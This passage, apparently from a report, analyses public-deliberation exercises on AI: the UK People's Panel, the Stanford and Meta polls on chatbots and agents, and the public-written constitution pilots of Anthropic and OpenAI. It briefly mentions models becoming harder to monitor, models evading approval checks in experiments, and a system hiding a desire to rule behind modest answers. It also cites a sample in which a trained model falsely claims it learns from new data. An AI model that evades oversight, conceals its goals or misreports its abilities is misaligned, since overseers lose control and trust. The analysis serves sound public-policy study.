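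The concern did not make it into any of the seven recommendations. This is weak evidence that members compared catastrophe with jobs and education and found it less important, because seven short recommendations, written in a morning, could not cover most of the week's discussion. Henrietta Hopkins, the lead facilitator, called them the tip of the iceberg. Climate change came up on Wednesday and again in the review, but it isn't in the recommendations either. Members also compared Britain unfavourably with the European Union on laws with real penalties, and one asked, "How are you going to regulate if you don't have repercussions?", but the recommendations don't include such laws.

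Two of the recommendations would still bear on catastrophic risk. A global governing body could deal with dangers that no country can contain alone, such as an engineered pathogen or a developer that moves to wherever the rules are weakest. The panel specified who should sit on this body but not what it could do, which matters more for preventing a catastrophe. A body with the power to inspect laboratories or stop the release of a model would be much better able to prevent one than a body that met once a year to exchange views.

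The flight recorder would be a tamper-proof record of a model's activity. It would stay private to protect intellectual property, but investigators could open it when something went wrong. Aviation has become safer partly because engineers learn from each crash how to prevent the next one. This approach works less well when the first accident could cause mass death. The recorder would be most useful after a near miss, for instance if a model had given someone laboratory instructions for a pathogen that was never released. It would do little about models that anyone can download, because a malicious user could run a copy without the recorder. Members admired the safety systems of both aviation and nuclear power, but nuclear power is the better guide for preventing mass death because it relies far more on preventing the first accident.

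### Why members became less afraid

The organisers wrote in an article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation that fear was the predominant emotion at the start, but the record from the time looks more mixed. When facilitators on the introductory call asked members for one word to describe their feelings about AI, the answers included "frightened", "nervous" and "trepidation", but also "curious", "intrigued" and "potential". One facilitator reported that "a number of participants left with fewer fears" at the end of the week.

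The organisers' explanation is that members learnt what AI could not do. In *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 3*, Davies reproduces an exchange in which a member asked ChatGPT who was prime minister. The chatbot gave January 2022 as the date of its last knowledge update and named Boris Johnson. The prime minister was Rishi Sunak, who was hosting the summit at Bletchley. Many members were surprised that such a model learns from data up to a certain date and has no live knowledge. The scientists also told them about AI's limits, and one member concluded that medical AI could not outdo an existing doctor where there was no data to learn from. A facilitator summed up the day: "Understanding the limits seems to help us be more hopeful." The organisers thought AI had become "less magical" to members and more like a tool.

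This is a good reason to be less afraid of a chatbot that secretly follows the news and has its own plans, but even in 2023 it didn't justify being less afraid of a catastrophe. Biologists had described many dangerous pathogens long before January 2022, so a model with out-of-date knowledge could still help someone misuse them. Experts who worry about loss of control mostly worry about later systems, and the Bletchley roundtable had said that the limits of current models were likely to recede.

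Those limits are now much weaker. Models still learn from data that ends at some date, but the chatbots of late 2026 can search the web, so they can name the prime minister and report today's weather. The limits on planning and acting matter more for catastrophic risk, and developers now offer AI agents that work through long tasks with little prompting. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that public models can complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The roundtable's description of AI systems as "relatively easily controlled" is also much less accurate now. The AI Security Institute, which Britain launched at the summit as the AI Safety Institute, found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that models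 increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A new panel that repeated the Wednesday session would learn about different limits, and might find them less comforting.

The chatbot session was probably not the only cause of the change. Members also met friendly scientists working on medicine and education, and found that senior people wanted to hear their opinions. The facilitator who reported that members had fewer fears also said they were more confident that they could challenge uses of AI that went against their interests. Without a before-and-after questionnaire and a control group, nobody can separate these effects or say how large the overall change was. One member remained "on the fence", but with different hopes and concerns from before.

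Six months later, at least one member was less optimistic. In *We can't shut the door once the horse has bolted*, June (2024) wrote that she had left London "feeling optimistic and positive and hopeful" but was now gravely worried that greed and power would win out over the good of humanity. She thought AI was moving faster than the panel had first believed, and asked whether there were sufficient safety policies to "pull the plug" if things got out of hand. This concern is closer to the summit's loss-of-control agenda than anything in the panel's official output, and she wrote about it without a facilitator asking questions.

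### How much the organisers shaped the result

Connected by Data was not a neutral host. It ran the panel partly in response to the summit's narrow focus, according to Computer Weekly's *Inclusive approaches to AI governance needed to engage public*. Both it and Mozilla, the panel's main funder, had signed the letter to Sunak. Abeba Birhane, the expert who helped members reflect on their first afternoon, came from the Mozilla Foundation. In an article for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, the organisers went further than the letter and argued that talk of "frontier" technology intentionally makes it harder for people to question how technology fits into their lives. Organisers who believe this are unlikely to give a panel a long and sympathetic briefing on frontier risk.

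On the other hand, an outside company ran the discussions, an independent evaluator followed the week, and the members don't sound like people who were easily led. In *Speech at AI UK Conference by member of People's Panel on AI*, Margaret (2024) recalled comments so "heated and passionate" that the facilitators could barely keep up in writing them down. The organisers' views probably affected the programme and the write-up of the results more than what anyone said in the room. In their chapter of the AI Fringe report, for instance, they argue that the test of government policy should be whether AI delivers public good, not "Did we prevent the worst harms?" No panel member is quoted as saying this. It also fits poorly with the request for safety systems against a weapon of mass destruction, since such systems are meant to prevent the worst harms.

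The organisers' case for the panel was that ordinary people can contribute to AI policy quickly and cheaply. Janet, another member, remembered someone telling the panel that citizens can't understand the technology. She answered that they can still ask, "What's the value? Does society want it?" Richard Milne of the Kavli Centre observed that the conversation was about people's lives, on which they are the experts, and hardly about AI. That argument is strong for job applications or social care but weaker for catastrophic risk, because nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, and whether a model can help a novice make a weapon is a technical matter.

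The industry chapter of the same Fringe report goes further and places existential risks outside the public's "sphere of influence". But Janet's questions also apply to these risks. Experts can estimate the chance of a disaster, but they have no special authority to decide how large a chance is acceptable in exchange for better medicine, or who should make that choice. To answer such a question, the panel would have needed a facilitator to ask it and a briefing on the estimates.

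The organisers put the project together in six weeks. Hopkins feared this was too rushed to do deliberation justice, but she changed her mind and began trying to use "lightning deliberation" elsewhere. By Thursday, members had discussed AI for about six hours. The panel's four days were close to the average for a citizens' jury or panel, but an average panel spreads its meetings over five weeks, which gives members time to read, talk to their families and have second thoughts. June had second thoughts after the recommendations were finished. Because the panel had only 11 members, a point in its review may have come from one persuasive person. The panel shows that a concern about AI and mass destruction can persist through a week spent mostly on other topics, but it can't show how common that concern is in England.

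### What came of it

The recommendations were well received. Antony Walker, the deputy head of the trade association techUK, told the panel that its presentation was the most important AI event of the week for him. Two members, Janet and Sharif, opened techUK's Digital Ethics Summit in December, and others took part in events about AI in schools. The organisers had not planned to continue the panel, but most members wanted to, so it met monthly by video call and Connected by Data committed staff time until the end of March 2024, according to *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 7* (2024). In a policy brief, the group called for every future AI summit to include a similar review by members of the public. Later campaigns for citizen deliberation developed this idea.

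There is little sign that the government acted on the recommendations. At an online discussion in March 2024, the organisers still listed getting policymakers to take them seriously as one of the challenges ahead. That month Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser and chair of one of the Bletchley roundtables, said she knew of no consultation process that would give the public a meaningful say on technologies such as AI, but thought it would be "very interesting" if there were one.

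The fifth recommendation, to keep the panel going, came closest to being met, though not by the government. Public Voices in AI, a research programme, commissioned Connected by Data to run a six-member advisory panel in 2024 and 2025. Margaret, Sharif and Adam from the original panel joined it and helped present its findings at an event in Parliament (Connected by Data, *Annual Report 2024–25*). In *Beyond Tech Experts* (2025), members of this second panel wrote that some of them had become more optimistic about AI and others more concerned. The paper is about how researchers and governments should involve the public, and the specific danger it singles out is schools adopting technology with too little thought for its effect on young learners.

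## The Stanford deliberative polls on chatbots and AI agents

On 28 and 29 October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States met by video to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Meta organised this deliberative poll with Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the Behavioural Insights Team, a policy consultancy. Two later polls dealt with AI agents, which take actions for a user, such as booking or paying. Meta ran one with Stanford in October 2024, and six companies took part in the other in November 2025.

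The three polls had nearly 3,000 participants in total, so they were unlikely to miss a common worry by chance, but all three were about product design.

### A weekend on chatbots

Meta said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) that it wanted public feedback to complement what it hears from experts and academics. The polling firm YouGov interviewed about 16,300 members of its opt-in online panels, and some 5,500 were interested in taking part. The organisers invited about 4,000 of these and put the other 1,500 in a control group. The split was random, according to *Beyond Polarization* (2026), a later study that reuses the data. Of those invited, 39 per cent took part, and 74 per cent of the control group (1,108 people) answered both questionnaires.

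*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) goes too far in describing the results as generalisable to the population of each country. YouGov weighted the answers by age, gender and education, but this doesn't correct for an interest in AI, and fewer than one in ten of the people interviewed took part in the discussions. Comparison with the control group can't reveal this bias either, because its members had also said they were interested.

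Participants met in small groups on a Stanford platform with automated moderation. The software manages the speaking queue, prompts people who have said little, intervenes when someone is uncivil and moves the group to the next proposal. The briefing materials gave arguments for and against each of 38 proposals. At the end of a discussion, each group wrote questions for the experts. Participants rated most proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support).

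The proposals covered twelve topics, including whether chatbots should tell people they are bots, which sources they should rely on, whether they may remember past conversations, how humanlike they should be, whether they may say offensive things, and whether people should be able to have romantic relationships with them.

### Separating deliberation from everything else

To isolate the effect of deliberation, the Stanford team subtracted the controls' change from the participants' (difference-in-differences):

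effect of deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (controls after − controls before)

One proposal was that chatbots should use a person's past conversations to improve the service "even if the user is not informed". In Brazil, participants' average rating of this proposal fell from 5.08 to 4.02, while the control group's rose by 0.09. The difference between these changes, −1.15, was the largest effect on any proposal in the four countries. The share of Brazilian participants in favour fell from 42 to 30 per cent.

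| Country | Participants' change | Controls' change | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −1.06 | +0.09 | −1.15 |
| Germany | −0.91 | −0.45 | −0.46 |
| Spain | −0.70 | −0.21 | −0.49 |
| United States | −0.97 | −0.37 | −0.60 |

In Germany, about half of the participants' change also occurred in the control group, who hadn't deliberated, and the rest is too small to rule out chance. Without the control groups, deliberation would seem to have had nearly the same effect in Germany as in Brazil. In the United States, the control group changed more than a third as much as the participants did.

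The method assumes that the two groups would have changed by the same amount if nobody had deliberated. Random division makes this plausible, but who turned up for the whole weekend was not random. In Brazil, the participants started out rating the proposal about past conversations 0.67 points lower than the controls did. A large effect can also come partly from a change among the controls. The largest effect in Germany, +1.009, was for chatbots taking their information mainly from the user's national organisations. The participants' rating rose by about 0.48 points, while the controls' rating fell by 0.53 for no obvious reason.

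Chang and colleagues made this comparison for 36 ratings in each of the four countries, 144 in all, and found 30 statistically significant differences. Chance alone would produce about seven at the threshold they used, so most of the 30 are probably real, including the Brazilian one, which also passes a much stricter threshold. Most of the ratings showed no significant difference. In the United States, only four of the 36 moved significantly more among participants than among controls. The Stanford team counts unchanged opinions as considered judgements too, because people kept them after hearing the counterarguments.

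### Tell me, and let me choose

The most popular option in all four countries was to tell users when they first register that they are talking to a chatbot. After deliberation, at most 5 per cent of participants in any country thought a chatbot never needed to disclose this. The share of American participants who wanted a reminder with every answer fell from 34 to 19 per cent.

The table gives the percentage of participants in favour of six other proposals after deliberation.

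| Proposal, shortened | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without telling the user | 30 | 25 | 38 | 34 |
| Use them if the user knows and can delete them | 83 | 81 | 88 | 78 |
| Be as humanlike as possible without telling the user | 24 | 15 | 19 | 19 |
| Be as humanlike as possible if the user knows | 63 | 58 | 62 | 52 |
| Respond to the user's emotional cues if the user knows | 68 | 76 | 69 | 61 |
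| Offer friendly companionship only, not romance | 78 | 78 | 77 | 73 |

In every country, only a minority supported chatbot memory and humanlike behaviour without disclosure, but a majority supported each if the user was told. Participants seem to have objected less to these features than to companies using them in secret. Even with informed users, however, more participants opposed than supported letting people use chatbots in any way they like, including for romantic relationships.

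The questionnaire made the finding about transparency likely because it presented the same feature with and without the user's knowledge, often one after the other, which draws attention to the difference. Telling users also has very little downside for them. A harder test would be a proposal in which openness made the chatbot slower or more expensive. The Brazilian result is more informative because deliberation made participants there like secret use less, and the control group had answered questions with the same wording.

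### From chatbots to agents

The October 2024 poll had 887 participants in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, and 1,033 controls. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025), participants discussed how agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences" and how agents and users should interact. The first question presupposes that agents should provide such experiences and covers only how they should do so.

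*Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, from CDDRL, the Stanford research centre that houses the lab, summarises the 19 proposals participants considered. Participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, rather than rely on a default setting or a single request for permission. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions before producing something, and to say so when they pick up on emotional cues. They were less comfortable with agents that complete tasks on their own without making this clear to the user. After deliberation, fewer participants thought that proactive agents are intrusive.

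*Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* reports that participants also favoured humanlike agents that respond to emotions. They preferred agents adapted to their region or culture to standardised ones. The 2023 poll took place in Europe and the Americas, so the similar results on transparency and control suggest that these preferences are not limited to the West, although the similarity of the questions may partly explain the results.

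Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI* concludes that the public in these countries broadly "supports a vision for personalized AI", and then describes "personal superintelligence" as being on the horizon. Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human abilities. Participants had given their views on memory, reminders and clarifying questions. Support for an assistant that remembers personal details is not evidence on whether anyone should build a superintelligence.

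The Industry-Wide Forum, a poll held in November 2025, had 503 participants in the United States and India. Cohere, Meta, Oracle and PayPal were the first companies to join, followed by DoorDash and Microsoft, as Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced in *DoorDash and Microsoft join Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum on Future of AI Agents*. The Collective Intelligence Project, which had made the risk ranking for OpenAI, advised the companies. Its own list of questions, in *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, included what leeway and limits agents should have, and how to trade off convenience, privacy, speed, effectiveness and oversight.

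Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks but were cautious about using them for medical and financial ones. They were more open to these riskier uses if the agent had safeguards for privacy or user control, such as needing the user's approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent. They also preferred an agent to ask about their cultural norms rather than guess from their location or language.

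Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said that more companies would join a 2026 forum with a wider scope. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, which invited papers for a symposium in July 2026, still listed only the 2025 Industry-Wide Forum.

### More positive about AI, but about which AI?

Participants tended to leave these events more positive about AI. In 2023, the share who thought it had a positive impact rose from 65.8 to 74.6 per cent in Spain and from 49.8 to 54.4 per cent in the United States. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026) collected the figures from several polls in its report on the American half of another Meta poll, which was held in November 2025 and was mainly about AI glasses. The Indian figures for 2025 come from the companion report (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2026).

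| Year | Country | Before, % | After, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Brazil | 77.6 | 81.7 |
| 2023 | Germany | 56.4 | 61.0 |
| 2023 | Spain | 65.8 | 74.6 |
| 2023 | United States | 49.8 | 54.4 |
| 2024 | India | 71.3 | 83.1 |
| 2024 | Nigeria | 77.2 | 88.7 |
| 2024 | Saudi Arabia | 75.5 | 83.9 |
| 2024 | South Africa | 62.7 | 63.8 |
| 2024 | Turkey | 76.0 | 87.8 |
| 2025 | India | 77.7 | 82.3 |
| 2025 | United States | 38.2 | 47.2 |

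The share rose in all eleven cases, so the pattern is unlikely to be an accident. It is less certain how much of the rise deliberation caused, because the difference-in-differences table for 2023 covers the proposals but not this question. Many participants also tried a chatbot for the first time around the event, and they may simply have enjoyed using it. The share of Americans who had used one rose from 60 to 71 per cent.

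Participants also learned about AI's faults from the briefings. In the United States, agreement that chatbots replicate the biases in their training data rose from 57 to 69 per cent over the same weekend, so people can evidently learn about a fault in a technology and still come to like it more.

The measure doesn't show what participants think about catastrophic risk, because it combines three questions about AI's effect on their own lives, including everyday life and work. Someone who saves an hour a day with a chatbot can truthfully report a positive impact while thinking that AI might one day kill millions of people. The Stanford figures also don't measure fear, whereas the People's Panel recorded that some members became less afraid.

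The American figures also suggest that the public mood got worse between polls. Before deliberation, the 2025 sample was 11.6 points below the 2023 sample. Even after deliberation, it was less positive than the 2023 sample had been at the start. The Stanford report gives the fall between the two after-deliberation figures as 9.7 points, but they differ by 7.2. Different people answered in the two years, and nobody asked them why, so concern about frontier AI is one of many possible explanations.

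### Whether anyone raised catastrophe

The organisers did not put catastrophic risk on the agenda of any of the three polls. In 2023, neither the proposals nor the questionnaire's eight general statements about AI concerned weapons, cyberattacks, systems that escape control or limits on how capable AI should become. The general statements covered efficiency, wrong answers, privacy, students' critical thinking, bias, creativity, fake news and loneliness. The 19 proposals in 2024 dealt with how agents remember, ask, inform and behave. The guiding questions in 2025 were how people should use agents and where they see the most value in them.

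Two of the 2023 proposals came close to addressing frontier AI risks. One would have allowed people to use chatbots however they wished "within legal bounds", and after deliberation it had majority support only in Brazil. The legal limit excludes the misuse that worries governments, such as building a biological weapon, which is a crime. The other would have stopped a chatbot built for a particular task from answering questions about anything else. Majorities in all four countries supported it, including 68 per cent of Americans. Such a rule would leave little room for general-purpose AI if it applied to every AI system, but participants were probably thinking of a shopping assistant that offers medical advice.

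Participants could still have raised catastrophe themselves. In 2023 the organisers asked participants what messages they wanted to send to technology companies, which was the closest thing to an open question. The answers that Chang and colleagues report are about privacy, data security and openness about the use of data. Their conclusions also say that participants highlighted risks "such as job displacement, privacy violations, and the spread of misinformation". No proposal was about jobs, so participants raised at least one subject from outside the list. If many had talked about AI wiping out humanity, Chang and colleagues would probably have mentioned that too.

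This is only modest evidence of a lack of concern. The words "such as" leave room for other risks, and after two days on chatbot design, participants were likely to focus on that when asked for messages to chatbot makers. The 2023 report is mainly quantitative and leaves participants' arguments to later publications. The summaries of the 2024 and 2025 polls don't mention catastrophe either, but they are only a few paragraphs long and would omit most of what several hundred people said. Researchers could settle this by searching the discussion transcripts for words such as "weapon", "extinction" and "take over", and counting how many groups used them unprompted.

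Meta's poll on AI glasses shows that a poll can mention frontier AI without covering the dangers that governments use the term to discuss. The two 2026 reports list it in their tables of results as the forum on "Frontier AI and AI Wearables". The American briefing materials defined frontier AI, and the share of American participants who could identify an accurate description of it rose from 51 to 79 per cent. The proposals they then discussed were about when glasses should record, who should set the rules for wearing them, and which data participants would share.

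Participants also learned little about how the technology works. Only 47 per cent correctly answered a question on how AI models learn, up from 40 per cent, and 13 per cent knew what kind of data language models use. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab concludes that deliberation clarified definitions without necessarily improving this understanding. Participants in a poll on loss of control would need to understand more, because it is hard to judge whether a system might pursue a goal its makers didn't intend without knowing something about how training gives it goals.

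### Does a confirm button bear on loss of control?

Support for human approval is the finding closest to the concerns of the Bletchley summit. Meta files it under "Human Oversight", a term AI safety researchers also use. An agent that needs permission to send money, run a program or contact anyone is less dangerous, whatever its goals are, because it has less opportunity to escape control.

But participants could want to approve payments without fearing a loss of control over AI. Agents make mistakes, and the risk of a wrong transfer or a wrong dose is reason enough to check. Someone worried about AI takeover and someone worried about a duplicate purchase would give the same answer. The caution about medical and financial tasks fits the worry about mistakes at least as well, since ordinary errors harm users most in these areas.

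Participants also treated user approval as a condition for letting agents do more. This could mean that they wanted agents restrained, or that they would let agents handle bank accounts and prescriptions once an approval step was in place. Which reading is right depends on what participants would want if approval turned out to be a weak safeguard, for example because users of a busy agent start confirming everything without looking. The published results don't cover that case.

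Requiring the user's approval also doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because a person who wants help with a pathogen would approve every step. Protection against that person has to come from someone else, such as the developer or the state. A system that evades control would get around such checks, as some models have in laboratory experiments. Whether developers can build an approval step that a very capable agent can't bypass is a technical question that polling the public can't settle.

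Some of the language in the discussions about glasses sounds more like a fear of losing control. One participant said, "We should control the glasses," and not the other way around. In India, support for glasses that decide by themselves when to record fell from 52.5 to 39.4 per cent, and support for letting the AI assistant decide how people may use them in public fell from 62 to 50 per cent. Privacy was the main reason, but when the organisers asked participants to imagine the same glasses in ten years, some also objected that people might lose critical thinking skills and personal autonomy. That resembles the passive kind of loss of control, though it concerns one person's habits rather than a society's.

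The evidence for these falls is also weaker than for the ones from 2023. The American report on the glasses compares the control group with the participants only before the event, so readers can't subtract the control group's change from the participants' change.

### Companies choose the subject, Stanford checks the balance

The sponsors had considerable influence over the polls' content. Meta selected the four countries for 2023, all of which have many Meta users, and two of its teams helped choose the topics. For the 2025 forum, Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* promised feedback on "complex questions the AI industry is considering while developing AI agents". A question the industry isn't considering, such as whether to develop a certain kind of agent at all, has no obvious way onto such an agenda. This is part of a broader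 objection to company-run deliberation.

Companies can fairly defend the individual proposals by saying they asked about things they can change, such as adding a delete button to a chatbot, rather than, say, an arms control treaty. But this doesn't explain the absence of frontier risk, because some of the sponsors make decisions about that too. In July 2023, three months before the first poll, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that anyone could download and modify. Whether a company should release models this way, when users can then remove the safeguards, was an open question with serious arguments on both sides. Meta could act on the answer, so the question would have suited a deliberative poll very well.

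Stanford has several safeguards against bias. An advisory committee vetted the 2023 materials and supplied many of the experts. In 2025 the reviewers included the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, the Collective Intelligence Project, and academics from two Indian institutions. They checked the materials for balance and accuracy, and some answered participants' questions live. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab published detailed tables for 2023, including results that were probably unwelcome to Meta, such as the opposition to using conversations without telling people. According to the lab, Meta also supports independent researchers who will evaluate the data and publish papers on it.

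Most participants seem to have found the process fair. In the American poll on glasses, 87 per cent rated the event valuable. But one in five agreed that the platform had sometimes tried to influence the group's opinions. This deserves a closer look because the platform is software that controls when to prompt people and when to move on.

These safeguards cover only how a proposal is treated once it is on the list. Even if a reviewer makes sure that the arguments for and against romantic chatbots are equally strong, the poll still contains nothing about pathogens. To guard against a narrow agenda, the lab could let the advisory committee add a few proposals that the sponsors didn't choose. It could also ask every participant at the end what the companies had failed to ask about, and publish the answers in full.

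The polls' effect on Meta's products is harder to determine. After the 2024 poll, Meta promised to disclose more about how it uses the results, and the Stanford lab planned calls with past participants to tell them about the company's response. On its pages about the 2024 and 2025 polls, both updated in March 2026, Meta lists the findings and calls the polls important steps towards understanding the public. The pages don't name any feature that Meta added, dropped or changed because of the polls.

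The July 2026 symposium, titled "Understanding AI Adoption", indicates what the sponsors and the lab hope to get from this work. The suggested topics included trust, perceived risks and ways to overcome "obstacles for AI adoption". From that point of view, public caution is something to understand and then reduce. This is often reasonable, as when someone avoids a useful tool because of a misunderstanding, but it suits catastrophic risk badly because the public might be right to be cautious.

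Company sponsorship can't be the whole explanation for the missing subject. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll on AI regulation that the lab held in October 2025, in which 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed proposals from a Colorado law on AI and consumers. The agenda was legislation rather than product design, and it included the legal duties of developers. But the law covers algorithms that make predictions and decisions about people, in areas such as employment, healthcare and housing, and not generative AI. Participants could discuss how strictly the state should regulate a program that screens tenants, but again they were not asked what it should do about a model that could help someone make a weapon.

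## The pilots in which the public helped write rules for AI models

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have run pilots in which members of the public helped write or revise the rules for how a model should answer, whereas participants in the deliberative polls rated proposals that other people had written. A developer can use such rules directly in training, so the public's influence on a model is easier to trace in these pilots than in Meta's polls. The rules are also public, so readers can search them for mentions of catastrophic risk.

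### How 1,127 statements became 75 principles

Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2023 pilot with 1,002 Americans, builds on Constitutional AI, the company's own training method, in which the developer writes a list of principles called a constitution. A model in training produces two answers to a prompt, an AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and training makes answers like that one more likely. The method appealed to the Collective Intelligence Project because written principles steer a model directly, according to its *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI*.

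Participants contributed 1,127 statements on Polis, an open-source platform for large online discussions. They had to vote on 30 statements before adding one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. Moderators reduced the total to 275. As in the risk ranking for OpenAI, they removed statements they couldn't act on, including "The AI should report illegal activity", because a new principle doesn't give a chatbot a way to contact the police.

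To choose among the 275, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. Polis sorts voters into groups with similar voting patterns, and here it found two, one nearly twice as large as the other. A statement's score is the estimated share of one group that agrees with it, multiplied by the share of the other:

consensus = P(agree in group A) × P(agree in group B)

If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree with a statement, its score is 0.72. If everyone in the larger group agrees but only half of the smaller group does, the score is 0.5, even though about 82 per cent of all voters agree.

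*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, which is only partly right because the formula lets the smaller group block a statement that a large majority wants. But the formula protects a minority only if its members vote alike. If a tenth of each group disagrees with a statement, it scores 0.81 and passes.

Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring public statements until they had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They chose 95 to match the number of distinct ideas in Anthropic's own constitution, because they expected training to work best with a list of similar length and density. They then merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, which left 75 principles.

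The rewording removed two participants' references to what an AI system might want. Three statements said that AI should never control humans, should not rule them, and "should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans". They became a single principle, "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which doesn't mention ambition. Similarly, a statement that AI should not "wish to eradicate humans" became part of a rule against responses that "act to eradicate humanity". What an AI system might want is central to the worry about loss of control, because a system that wanted to rule people could give modest answers until it had the opportunity.

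### What the two constitutions contain on catastrophe

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) reproduces the public's list of principles next to the company's. The table shows how many principles in each list clearly deal with each of four subjects.

| Subject | Public's 75 principles | Anthropic's 58 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 0 | 0 |
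| Danger to humanity as a whole | 1 ("threaten humanity or act to eradicate humanity") | 3 (one is "less existentially risky for the human race") |
| AI gaining power or control | 1 ("control, rule, or lead humans") | 3 (one is "less of a desire for any kind of power and control") |
| Shutdown | 0 | 0, but 1 mentions "self-preservation" |

A more generous count would include a few others, such as the public's principle about respecting human autonomy. The gap is also partly due to editing, because Huang and colleagues merged the public's duplicates, whereas Anthropic's list repeats itself (the word "harmless" appears six times). But Anthropic's list covers dangers that the public's doesn't, including AI systems replicating themselves and acquiring "unnecessary capabilities and powers". The participants had received no briefing on AI risk, so they were unlikely to think of these.

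However, participants did raise catastrophe themselves. The two public principles in the table combine five statements. The one about threatening humanity was a seed statement, but participants wrote the other four, which all had enough support in both groups to pass. Four of 275 statements is a small share, but moderators removed duplicates before the vote, so more people may have had the same thought.

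The constitution doesn't show how much this mattered to them. Huang and colleagues gave every principle equal weight, although they thought some probably mattered more to people than others. The rule against eradicating humanity therefore has the same weight as "Choose the response that is more convenient". The risk ranking for OpenAI had the opposite weakness, since it measured priority but not agreement.

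The organisers also tagged the seed statement that the AI "should be obedient to the user" as related to existential risk. Nothing like it appears among the 75 principles, so it presumably scored too low. Participants may just have disliked the word "obedient", but there is also a good safety reason to hesitate, since an obedient model would obey people who want a weapon.

The public's list gives a model grounds to refuse such requests, even though it doesn't mention weapons. One principle rules out advice on unlawful acts. Another favours a model that users can't lead astray "through tricks, such as claiming training mode". This is a shrewd addition because someone who wants help with a pathogen will probably have to trick the model into giving it. But a third principle favours answering questions "without filter". Huang and colleagues left it to the model to decide which principle should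 take priority in a conflict.

### What training on the public's principles changed

Anthropic trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one using Anthropic's own and the other the public's. They scored within half a percentage point of each other on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The model with the public's constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, especially on disability, which the public's principles mention and Anthropic's don't. These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to the same principles.

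Even in 2023, the tests revealed little about catastrophic risk. Raters tried to provoke harmful answers, but none of the tests dealt specifically with weapons or gave a model a chance to seek power. Huang and colleagues also did not measure how well the models followed individual principles. *C3AI* (2025), a later study of how to write and evaluate constitutions, noted that this had still not been investigated. It is therefore unknown whether the principle about threatening humanity had any effect.

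Some sample answers suggest that a model can follow principles too literally. When someone asked for a very scary story about death, the model with the public's constitution declined, apparently because of the principle "Choose the response that is least scary". When someone asked if it could learn new things, it answered "Absolutely!" and said that more data made it smarter. The other model answered that its initial training determined its knowledge and that it didn't learn from new experiences.

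The public's list favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". Training on it seems to have taught the model to claim that it learns from its mistakes without giving it the ability to do so. A principle about threatening humanity could fail in the same way, by teaching a model to sound harmless without making it harmless. One of Anthropic's own principles had this problem too, since it favours responses that imply the system "only has desires for the good of humanity". Comparing pairs of answers is a poor way to find out whether the system has any such desires.

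### OpenAI's ten grants

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding "what rules AI systems should follow", within the limits of the law (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). Nearly 1,000 teams applied. Moats and Ganguly found in *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (2024) that almost all the winning projects were variations on Polis, probably because the call asked for methods that could involve at least 500 people and gave a Polis-like system as an example.

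| Project | What the team tested |
|---|---|
| Case Law for AI Policy | Judging answers to specific cases, such as a guest who won't leave a flat |
| Collective Dialogues | Writing policies from online discussions, with help from GPT-4 |
| Deliberation at Scale | Video calls between three or four people, with an AI facilitator |
| Democratic Fine-Tuning | A chatbot that asks people for the values behind their opinions |
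| Aligned | Rating guidelines with a method like social media's "community notes" |
| Generative Social Choice | Condensing many opinions into a short list that represents people fairly |
| Inclusive.AI | Voting methods for disabled Americans and people in the global south |
| Rappler | Focus groups online and in person |
| Ubuntu-AI | Paying African artists whose work trains an image generator |
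| Recursive Public | Repeated rounds of discussion, with AI grouping statements by theme |

When OpenAI shared the teams' code in January 2024, it briefly described each project. None of the descriptions mentions catastrophic risk, but two of the projects came close to the subject.

One pilot, Collective Dialogues, developed rules for how AI assistants should handle medical advice, vaccines, and wars and conflicts. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (Konya, Schirch and colleagues, 2023) describes the process. For the policy on war, 300 Americans learnt about the issue, wrote down their views and voted on each other's. GPT-4 turned the views with the broadest support into draft clauses, from which the organisers picked a first version. Experts revised it, another 300 people commented, and about 1,000 more voted on the result. The process took around two weeks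 and cost just under $10,000.

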